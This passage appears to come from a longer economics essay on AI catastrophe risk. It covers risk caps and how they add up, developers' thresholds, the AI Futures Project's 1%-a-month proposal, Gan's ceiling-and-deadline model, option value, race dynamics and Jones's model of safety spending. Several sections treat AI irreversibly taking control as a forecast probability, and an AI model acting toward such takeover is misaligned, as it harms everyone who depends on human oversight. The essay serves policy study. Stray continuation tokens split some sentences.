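The effect of a cap depends on where it is set, and it is hard to say how to choose that level. Expected value supplies a kind of cap, such as 1 in 600 for a gain of 0.2 units, but this cap changes with the size of the gain and so adds nothing to the original calculation. A cap fixed in advance applies regardless of the gain. At 0.75%, people would have to fund the programme even if it took their whole income for the decade, which would mean giving up 10 units for a benefit of 0.6.

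A loose cap can do harm if officials treat any risk below it as safe enough. At 2%, they could save the 0.2 units but give up a benefit three times as large. Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. This requires them to weigh costs and benefits in the middle range, where a single cap handles them worst.

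The cap of 0.1% equals the upper nuclear limit over a decade, though it may look absurdly strict. Anyone who would apply that limit to each person's chance of dying in a global catastrophe must reject both options in the worked case. They could then fall back on Roy's rule and take the less dangerous option, or raise the cap until an option meets it. Either way they would choose the programme, but a cap does little to limit risk if people raise it whenever it is inconvenient.

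A cap also treats a reduction in risk differently depending on whether it brings the risk below the cap. With a cap of 0.75%, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.76% earns no credit, although it is worth 0.29 units. The further cut to 0.74% is worth only a twelfth as much but is compulsory.

Caps still have advantages. People can apply one without agreeing on what survival is worth, and a developer cannot get around it by promising larger benefits. A cap would also forbid the double-or-nothing bets with the world that maximizing expected value would allow. These are good reasons to want a limit, but they don't show what the limit should be.

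### How limits add up

A limit of 1% a month sounds much stricter than it is. Someone who runs exactly that risk every month has an 11% chance of catastrophe in a year, by the hazard arithmetic at the start. If the limit applies to each company separately, the total also grows with the number of companies:

| Companies, each at 1% a month | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance in three years |
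|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 66% |
| 10 | 70% | 97% |

Limits per project have the same weakness, since a developer can split one dangerous project into several that each pass. Limits on added risk have it too. Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI developers judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Each release can then pass while the total risk keeps rising, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. European transport regulators use a similar test, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, which works well for railways because existing railways are safe.

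The obvious fix is to cap the total risk for the whole period and divide it among the companies and months. Keeping three companies to a combined risk of 1% over a decade, as in the worked case without the programme, would mean limiting each to about 1 in 36,000 a month. Somebody would also have to allocate the total and refuse companies that arrived after it had been used up.

### What AI companies and governments have adopted

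At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks that list which capabilities would trigger extra safeguards or a pause. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), these thresholds are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A typical threshold is whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Capability is only a proxy for risk, because the danger also depends on who wants to misuse the model and what obstacles they face.

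*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends stating the tolerated risk as a probability and a severity. Its example limit is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At the time, no developer had explicitly set such a limit.

Who should choose the number is also unsettled. The think tank CFG found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally thought that neither AI companies nor governments should set AI thresholds on their own.

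The newest proposals for legislation set numerical thresholds for the size of a model and its developer, not for the probability of catastrophe. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reports the framework's thresholds as 10²⁵ training operations, together with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". He also proposed letting the government block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". The essay gives no figure for either phrase.

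### One percent a month

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists a limit on risk as one of four ways for the US government to slow AI development. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk that each company will incur over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and could require, for example, less than 1% existential risk per company per month.

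The figure comes from an illustrative forecast of the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Risk limits might lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over 18 months and three companies, a 40% chance comes to 0.95% per company per month. If the limits stretched the period to 30 months, the same total risk would allow only 0.57%. The group adds that early months would probably be safer than later ones, so the cap for a single month would have to be higher than the average.

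The AI Futures Project itself calls the limit "enormously high" and compares it with the standard for aircraft:

| Activity | Limit | Status | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Regulator's standard | 1 in 114,155 for a plane that never lands |
| UK nuclear plant | Risk of death of 1 in 10,000 (unacceptable above this) | Regulator's standard | 1 in 10,000 |
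| AI, damage to critical infrastructure | 10% a year | Illustration | 1 in 10 |
| AI, existential catastrophe | About 1% per company per month | Proposal | 1 in 9 |

One company at the proposed limit would run about 13,000 times the yearly risk that US regulators allow for the plane, and the loss would be far worse. The aviation limit is also easier to check, because a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year at that limit would have a catastrophic failure about once every twenty years, and investigators could learn from it. Nobody can check a limit on existential risk against a record of past failures.

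The proposal sets its cap at the level of risk the United States could achieve alone, so if no option meets the cap, it raises the cap until one does. This may be the best available policy if China will not slow down, but that is not evidence that a 40% chance of losing control is acceptable. With the values used in the worked case, that chance is an expected loss of 48 units.

### Gan's ceiling and deadline

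A strict cap could delay AI for years, and a government that fears a rival will also want to limit the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the hazard rate and a deadline. Under the deadline, no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control during the same period that the AI Futures Project considers.

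The danger has two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard is the danger of creating a stronger model, and it accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. If a laboratory progressed at half the speed and learned nothing about safety, its total state hazard would double and its total step hazard would stay the same. Slowing down therefore helps mainly by giving safety research time to work. At any moment,

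hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

The regulator has to commit to a rule before knowing how productive safety research is. Gan shows why a guarantee then needs a lower bound on that productivity:

1. In the scenario, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge. The ceiling is 0.0492, about 57 times lower.
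2. Safety knowledge must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings.
3. If all computing power went to safety research and it were as productive as the central estimate, each halving would take about 2.9 months. Meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.
4. Development lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.
5. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as the central estimate, no policy can keep both promises.

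A regulator who cannot rule out productivity close to zero can't guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected state hazard.

Gan also constructs a policy that keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as estimated. For the first 12 months the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, and capability doesn't advance. It then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so this path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest continues to go to safety. At the central estimate of productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 2%, against 75% at full speed. If productivity is only 69% of the estimate, the policy's risk rises to 8%. Customers get no AI services until month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the services' value.

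Better evidence would reduce how much customers lose under the promise. If the regulator could rule out anything below the central estimate, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1% over five years. Gan's results do not establish whether any policy works between 57% and 69%.

The ceiling alone would allow a much higher risk than these results show. A laboratory that ran at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policy does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. Again, a monthly limit protects far less than it seems to. A limit on the cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

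Nearly all the inputs are judgments:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed period and its risk | 18 months, 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk under risk limits | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Companies and permitted delay | 3 companies, 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Productivity of safety research | Removes 8.3% of later hazard a month at its usual share of computing power | Fitted to the 75% and 40%, treating the risk limits as a 12-month pause |
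| Ceiling | 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% per company | Set so that one way of obeying it uses exactly 12 months of delay |
| Split between state and step hazard | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Past trend, assumed to continue |

The central estimate of productivity is the weakest of these. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and the estimate is a restated guess about what a year of delay would achieve. Gan also assumes that knowledge gained on early models fully protects later ones. If half of it were lost, the policy would require safety research to be more productive than the central estimate. Doubling the full-speed period to 36 months would raise the loss from 13% of five-year services to 43%.

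The deadline is also open to dispute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times the computing power for AI, not a lead of a few months in research. If that advantage allowed 24 months of delay instead of 12, the minimum productivity in Gan's argument would fall from 57% to about 41%.

### Limiting what can be measured

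A cap on the probability of catastrophe also requires someone to measure that probability. The AI Futures Project warned in its August proposal that companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and that a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. In November, Westover (2026) argued on the group's blog, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, that companies don't yet know, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy commercial pressure, and companies could continue dangerously with the auditors' approval. Waiting for an assessor to find danger may also mean stopping too late.

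Computing power is easier to audit than the probability of catastrophe. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies devote to improving AI capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year, which they think would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Gan shows that fixed shares of computing power determine when each capability arrives but do not fix the risk, which depends on how well safety research works. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares for customers and safety research raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if that research achieves nothing, because dangerous models spend longer in operation.

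A regulator can therefore verify a limit on computing power without knowing how much risk remains, but nobody can yet verify a limit on the risk itself. Westover would start with restrictions on AI research and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. That order seems right, but a year of delay may not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

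## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

A cap delays a technology until it is safe enough, but delay can also make sense to someone who sets no cap and maximizes expected utility. A person who takes an irreversible step gives up the chance to act on what she learns later, and the value of that chance is called option value.

### The option to decide later

Suppose a new technology would bring a gain worth 1.5 years of consumption. Its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 2%, and survival is worth 120 years of consumption, as in the worked case. The average risk is 1%, so the expected loss is 1.2 years and proceeding now is worth 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 years.

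Suppose people can first wait for a study that reveals the true risk, and that the delay reduces the gain by 0.1. If the risk is zero, they proceed and gain 1.4. If it is 2%, proceeding would be worth 1.4 − 2.4 = −1, so they abandon the technology and get nothing. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.7, more than twice as much as proceeding now. This calculation uses only expected value, without risk aversion or a precautionary rule.

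Waiting is no longer the better choice if it reduces the gain too much. If it reduced the gain by 1.0, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than the value of proceeding at once. The two options are equally good when the reduction is 0.9. For some technologies, the losses from delay include lives, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed a timing model for such cases.

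Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about building on wilderness, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. People who preserve a forest now can still cut it down later, but they can't do the reverse. If they may later learn how much the forest is worth, a calculation that ignores this will favor building too soon. The OECD lists three conditions for the effect: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Removing any one of them from the example makes it better to proceed:

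| Version of the example | Proceed now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| People already know that the risk is 1% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| People can withdraw the technology after the study, before it does any harm | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In the last row, people who proceed get the full 1.5 if the technology is safe. If it isn't, they withdraw it and keep the 0.1 they have already gained.

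Without learning, waiting is worth 0.2. The prospect of learning adds 0.5, which economists call the quasi-option value, and brings the total to 0.7. The information itself is worth less, 0.4, because people who expected to learn nothing would proceed now and get 0.3. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the two quantities are distinct, although one bounds the other.

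### When the prospect of learning justifies less caution

The choice in the example is all or nothing. Other dangers build up with use, as with carbon dioxide or asbestos, and people have to decide how much to use while the science is still unsettled. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, model this with two periods. People consume c₁ of a substance now and c₂ later. A fraction δ of what they consume now remains in the environment, and each unit of the accumulated total does an unknown amount of damage x. In the second period they are left with

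c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)

The model compares two societies that face the same risk. One expects research to improve its estimate of x before it chooses c₂, and the other expects to learn nothing. Expecting to learn has two opposing effects on how careful a society is now. The society can adjust later, so it has less need to make sacrifices before it knows whether they are necessary. But its later consumption will depend heavily on what the research finds, which makes its future more uncertain. People who save more when their future becomes riskier will respond by consuming less now.

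Gollier and colleagues find that better information leads to more precaution today only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. For a utility function v, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly a riskier future makes someone save. With CRRA utility, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition is γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. The prospect of learning therefore justifies consuming less now if γ is 0.5, makes no difference if γ is 1, and justifies consuming more now if γ is 2, as in several earlier examples.

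The result is basically the same whether or not people can remove the substance later. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that these other effects give the advice to stay more flexible when more is uncertain "a weak economic basis". *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize, but agrees that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods (a high γ under CRRA utility).

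This weakens a common extension of the argument, that people should use less of any technology with accumulating harms because scientists will soon know more. It doesn't undermine the example, where people either take the risk or don't and the curvature of utility hardly matters.

### Learning by waiting or by using

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds, according to *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985). *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the same assumption about technologies such as generative AI. In its model, a new technology improves faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses and cause a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes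 it less likely that one is coming. A risk-neutral planner should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where misuse would do the least damage.

In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster. If it is going to cause one, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and each sector that uses the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to abandon it. The chance that the technology will cause a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the planner starts adopting it after about 18 years and finishes after about 40. If it improves by 3.8% a year, she starts after about nine years but takes almost 60 to finish. Faster progress delays adoption in the last sectors because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities,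 and because a short delay sacrifices little of the total benefit when most of it lies far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress speeds up adoption.

The case for waiting depends on the assumption that people learn just as fast without using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only through use, and that wider use makes it more likely to show up. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3 in each. Without learning, people should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below one third. Learning changes the best level of use in the first period:

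| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | None | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | None | 100% | None |

These figures come from Gans's payoffs without discounting, not from the manuscript's formulas, which contain algebraic errors. With a 40% chance of harm, full use loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But it reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the 60% chance of a safe second period is worth 0.6. If adoption is irreversible, people who would otherwise have fully adopted the technology hold back, because they will be stuck with whatever they adopt. Some people who would have adopted nothing try the technology on a limited scale to learn whether it is harmful.

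The two models therefore differ on where knowledge comes from. Gans accepts that laboratories can screen drugs and building materials, because these behave much the same way in use as in the laboratory. Laboratory tests are less informative about a social media algorithm, whose effects depend on how people change their behavior. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a compromise. A regulator either allows immediate release or requires a limited trial and uses its results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

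### A speed limit for a better-informed company

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose dangers may become clearer both through waiting and through use. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never scale it back. The company knows at least as much about the dangers as the regulator, who doesn't know what else the company may learn or exactly what it wants. The regulator works out the path she would choose given her own information and makes it an upper limit on the company's scaling, which changes as evidence arrives.

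Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other combination of limits and taxes gives society a better worst-case result. If the technology has a finite number of levels, theirs is also the only policy with that worst-case result that the regulator will never have reason to replace. Unlike maximin, their rule weighs the technology's possible outcomes by probability and applies the worst case only to what the regulator doesn't know about the company.

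The guarantee assumes that the company is always at least as willing to take risks as society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. If such a company stops below the limit, it has probably seen a danger that the regulator has not, and society benefits from its restraint. The argument does not cover a company that holds back for other reasons, such as protecting sales of an older product. The regulator must still estimate the risks and benefits that determine the limit.

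### When the decisive evidence comes too late

In the models of AI adoption, people can observe a disaster and then respond to it. After an extinction, nobody is left to respond, so using the technology is a very poor way to learn whether it is dangerous. Suppose people in the opening example proceed at once and survive. They had a 98% chance of surviving if the technology was dangerous and a 100% chance if it was safe. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 50% to 0.98/1.98, or 49.5%.

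Repeated use provides more evidence about whether the technology is dangerous, but it also risks causing a catastrophe. If every use carried the same risk, the chance that the technology was dangerous would fall to 5% after 146 uses without a catastrophe. A dangerous technology would have had a 95% chance of destroying everything by then.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. What people have learned is a good reason for this view. The absence of harm is a weaker reason, because it is strong evidence against common dangers but not against a rare catastrophe.

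Useful warnings have to come from smaller failures, tests or theory. They don't need to be very reliable to justify a short delay. Suppose that the study in the example detects a dangerous technology with probability λ and never raises a false alarm. People proceed if it finds nothing, so waiting is worth

0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × (1 − λ) × (−1) = 0.2 + 0.5λ

This is more than 0.3 whenever λ is above 20%, so a study that missed three quarters of dangerous technologies would still be worth waiting for. Estimating λ is harder, because testers have no past extinctions to check the study against. Smaller failures help only if they have the same causes as the large one, and a test on a weak AI system may provide little evidence about a stronger one. Theory can sometimes make up for the missing evidence. Astronomers can predict an asteroid impact without having seen one like it, because they understand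 orbits, but no theory of advanced AI is comparably reliable.

Waiting can also make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to cases in which a dangerous technology may become safe over time, for example through safety research. If the delay in the example also allowed researchers to halve the 2% risk, proceeding in the dangerous case would be worth 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2 instead of −1. This would raise the value of waiting from 0.7 to 0.8. The size of this benefit depends on how productive safety research is, which is the main unknown in Gan's model.

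### A rival who will not wait

So far the decision maker has controlled whether anyone uses the technology. Suppose instead that a rival will deploy it immediately, with the same risk, if she waits. Proceeding is still worth 0.3 to her, but waiting is now worth −1.2 because she bears the risk and gets none of the gain. If she knew the risk was 2%, proceeding would be worth −0.9 and waiting −2.4. Proceeding is better by 1.5 in both cases, so no information about the risk could change her choice, and the option to wait for that information is worth nothing.

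Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of the race to artificial general intelligence around this effect. It belongs to the literature on real options, which treats the chance to delay an investment as an asset. Let V be the value of the technology, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of catastrophe to each of two players, I the cost of deployment and S the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. The expected payoffs are

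- for the leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term (1 − π)D appears in the payoffs from both leading and following, so it cancels when a player compares them. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), each player will deploy as soon as V exceeds I/π. But the leader can expect to gain only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, and the two players together gain only if V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

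Suppose that π is 90%, I is 1 and D is 100. The players race to deploy once the technology is worth 1.1, even though the leader expects a loss until it is worth 12.2 and the two players combined expect a loss until it is worth 23.3. Tan calls the range from 1.1 to 12.2 the "suicide region". A larger D widens this range but doesn't make either player wait longer.

A warning shot, such as a serious but survivable AI accident, might therefore change very little. If it convinced both players that the chance of safety was only 50%, they would deploy once the technology was worth 2 to them, up from 1.1, even though the leader's break-even value would rise from 12.2 to 102. Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. A player who thinks her own system is 90% safe and her rival's is 80% safe gains 100 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 10 in expected safety by deploying first. This exceeds the cost of 1, so she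 would deploy even if the technology were otherwise worthless to her.

All of this depends on the rival deploying anyway. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back can expect to survive, so a higher cost of war does deter a first strike. Tan also cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Most real cases probably lie between these two. In the opening example, let q be the chance that the rival deploys if the decision maker waits. Waiting is worth 0.7(1 − q) − 1.2q, which is more than 0.3 if q is below about 21%.

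Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One is to share the gains. With the numbers above, the follower would have to receive about 48% of the technology's value before the players would wait as long as their joint interest requires. Another is to make the leader liable for twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player. Nobody could pay that if the catastrophe were global, but Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still deter some unsafe deployment. Inspections would help while both sides were far from success, because each could see that it had time to wait. When one side was close to success, inspections might reveal this and provoke the other into deploying an unsafe system first, so Tan would combine them with sharing the gains.

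## How much to spend against AI catastrophe

A government that cannot stop a race to build AI can still pay to make the technology safer. Economists' estimates of how much it should spend range from about 1% of national income to nearly all of it. The estimates differ mostly because economists disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how much preventing one is worth and what the money would achieve.

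### Jones's calculation

Jones imagines a person who divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If they survive, the future is worth V, discounted by a factor β. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c = y − x

At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much utility today as it adds through a better chance of survival:

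u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

x/c = [−δ′(x) × x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c) × c)]

The left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. The first bracket on the right is the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The right side multiplies this elasticity by the risk and by the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

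Jones first calculates a lower bound. If the elasticity is 0.01, the risk is 1% and life is worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. The 180 comes from dividing a $10 million value of a statistical life by yearly consumption of about $56,000 per person. The 120 in the worked case starts from the same $10 million. A 40-year-old American with 40 years left will have 30 left after a decade, which reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million, or about 134 years of consumption. Discounting that at 1% a year for ten years gives about 120.

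In its baseline case, the full model also assumes a 1% risk, half of which spending could remove. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Jones reports that the best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2% and wide ranges for most of the other inputs. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

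None of these figures includes people not yet born. Adding one future generation as large as the present one, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American today, triples the value of survival and raises the baseline optimum from 15.8% to 29.5%.

### Ten years of payments

These shares are too high given the inputs. Removing the entire 1% risk would be worth 1.2 years of consumption, or 12% of income a year for ten years, so a policy that removes only a third of the risk cannot be worth 15.8% a year.

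Jones's calculation uses inconsistent units. The model's period lasts ten years, and Jones counts a year's GDP as a tenth of the period's income when calculating the effect of spending. But Jones values survival at 120 times the period's income, although 120 years of consumption is only 12 times that income. In Jones's own baseline, spending a year's GDP uses up one year of consumption and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth 0.0025 × 120 = 0.3 years of consumption. Even the first dollar spent yields only about 42 cents of benefit.

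Correcting the units has the same effect on the equation as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's optimum for a 1% risk is therefore the right one for a 10% risk:

| Risk without spending | Future people counted | Jones's optimum, share of GDP a year | Optimum with ten years of costs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | None | 15.8% | 0 |
| 1% | One generation | 29.5% | 2.7% |
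| 2% | None | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | None | Not reported | 8.3% |
| 10% | None | Not reported | 15.8% |

With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. In the simulations, the best amount is zero in roughly five in six runs, up from a third. The lower bound of 1.8% still holds as a share of one year's income. Spread over a decade, that is 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion a year for the United States.

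The lower bound is positive where the corrected baseline is zero because a constant elasticity makes the first dollars extremely productive, whereas Jones's baseline assumes they achieve little more than later ones. The programme in the worked case passes easily because it buys ten times as much safety per dollar as Jones's baseline. So the case for spending depends much more on how effectively money reduces risk than Jones's results suggest.

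### Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones uses Covid-19 to motivate the large figures. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In the same proportion, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. But Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up. In an earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow, people would pay 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%.

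Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* points out that Covid deaths were plain to see and the cost of preventing them was well defined, while neither is true of AI. Climate change may be a closer parallel, and the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing it and limiting its harm.

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) uses asteroid defense as evidence of what people pay to avoid extinction itself. A strike that destroys the United States has a probability of about 2.4 in a million per year. Suppose that American efforts have halved this at a cost of $3 billion. Over ten years they would save about 4,000 American lives on average, at $0.75 million each, which is a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. If survival were worth 12 years of consumption instead of 120, the programme in the worked case would not be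 worth its cost, since it needs survival to be worth at least 40 years.

People may mind extinction less than the sum of the deaths it would involve, but Chevalier's other explanation, that the public has trouble judging very small probabilities, seems more likely. In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults said asteroid defense should be NASA's top priority, and only 9% said NASA should not do it at all. A budget that the public has hardly examined is weak evidence of how much people value survival.

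Another argument is that the usual value is too low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) notes that people who risk their own lives may have children who survive them, whereas extinction would leave no descendants. People's willingness to take personal risks for higher pay may therefore overstate how much extinction risk they would accept.

### How likely is it?

Jones's 1% is deliberately low. The survey of AI researchers that produced the 5% median had a much higher mean. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the question gave a mean of 16.2%. The audience at the event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, but people who attend a talk on extinction are not a random sample.

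More recent forecasts specify dates and death tolls. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June 2026. It asked them for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

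| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
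| "Superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction | AI catastrophe | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both prominent in AI debates | AI catastrophe | Below 0.01% and above 95% |

The last three rows come from Growiec and Prettner. The rows are not strictly comparable because they cover different events. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is far more likely than extinction and costs about a tenth as much, measured by the value of a statistical life.

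The expected loss is proportional to the probability, so a government that gives every researcher's answer equal weight should use the mean answer, not the median. With its units corrected, Jones's model recommends spending 8.3% of GDP a year against a decade-long risk at the median probability of 5%, and about 21% at the mean of 16.2%. But most of these forecasts cover much more than a decade. The 2026 experts' median for rapid progress rises from 1% in 2030 to 5% in 2050, so it is probably close to the 2.4% threshold in the mid-2030s. Their median for slow progress stays well below that threshold.

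Lashkari lists several reasons to distrust the researchers' numbers, including overconfidence and sensitivity to wording, and quotes critics who say the questions took the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. For someone averse to unknown odds, Lashkari suggests applying maximin to the range of credible probabilities. With a range from 0.01% to 95%, the most pessimistic forecast would determine the budget.

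### What the money would achieve

No one has measured how much a given sum lowers the chance of catastrophe. Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk is a guess, which is why the fraction varies from 0 to 99% in the simulations. The reduction in risk that would justify the spending is easier to calculate. By the same arithmetic as for Nordhaus's asteroid, 1% of income a year for ten years is worth paying if it lowers the risk by at least 1 in 1,200. For 0.1% of income, the reduction must be at least 1 in 12,000.

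The nearest thing to evidence on effectiveness is another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm over five years in 24 areas of risk, where "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at 10% or more in 18 areas if current trends continue. With "pragmatic mitigations", their estimates stayed above 10% in five areas, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, and above 5% in all 24. The experts evidently think these mitigations would help a good deal but leave much of the danger. However, the survey's threshold for catastrophe is far below extinction, so the answers can't fill the gap in Jones's model.

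Lashkari raises the more basic difficulty that Jones treats safety spending as separate from decisions about how fast to develop AI, while most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop it. A month's delay reduces output even if nobody spends money on safety research. The "spending" is then mainly the benefits people give up, and a research budget would include only part of it.

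### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

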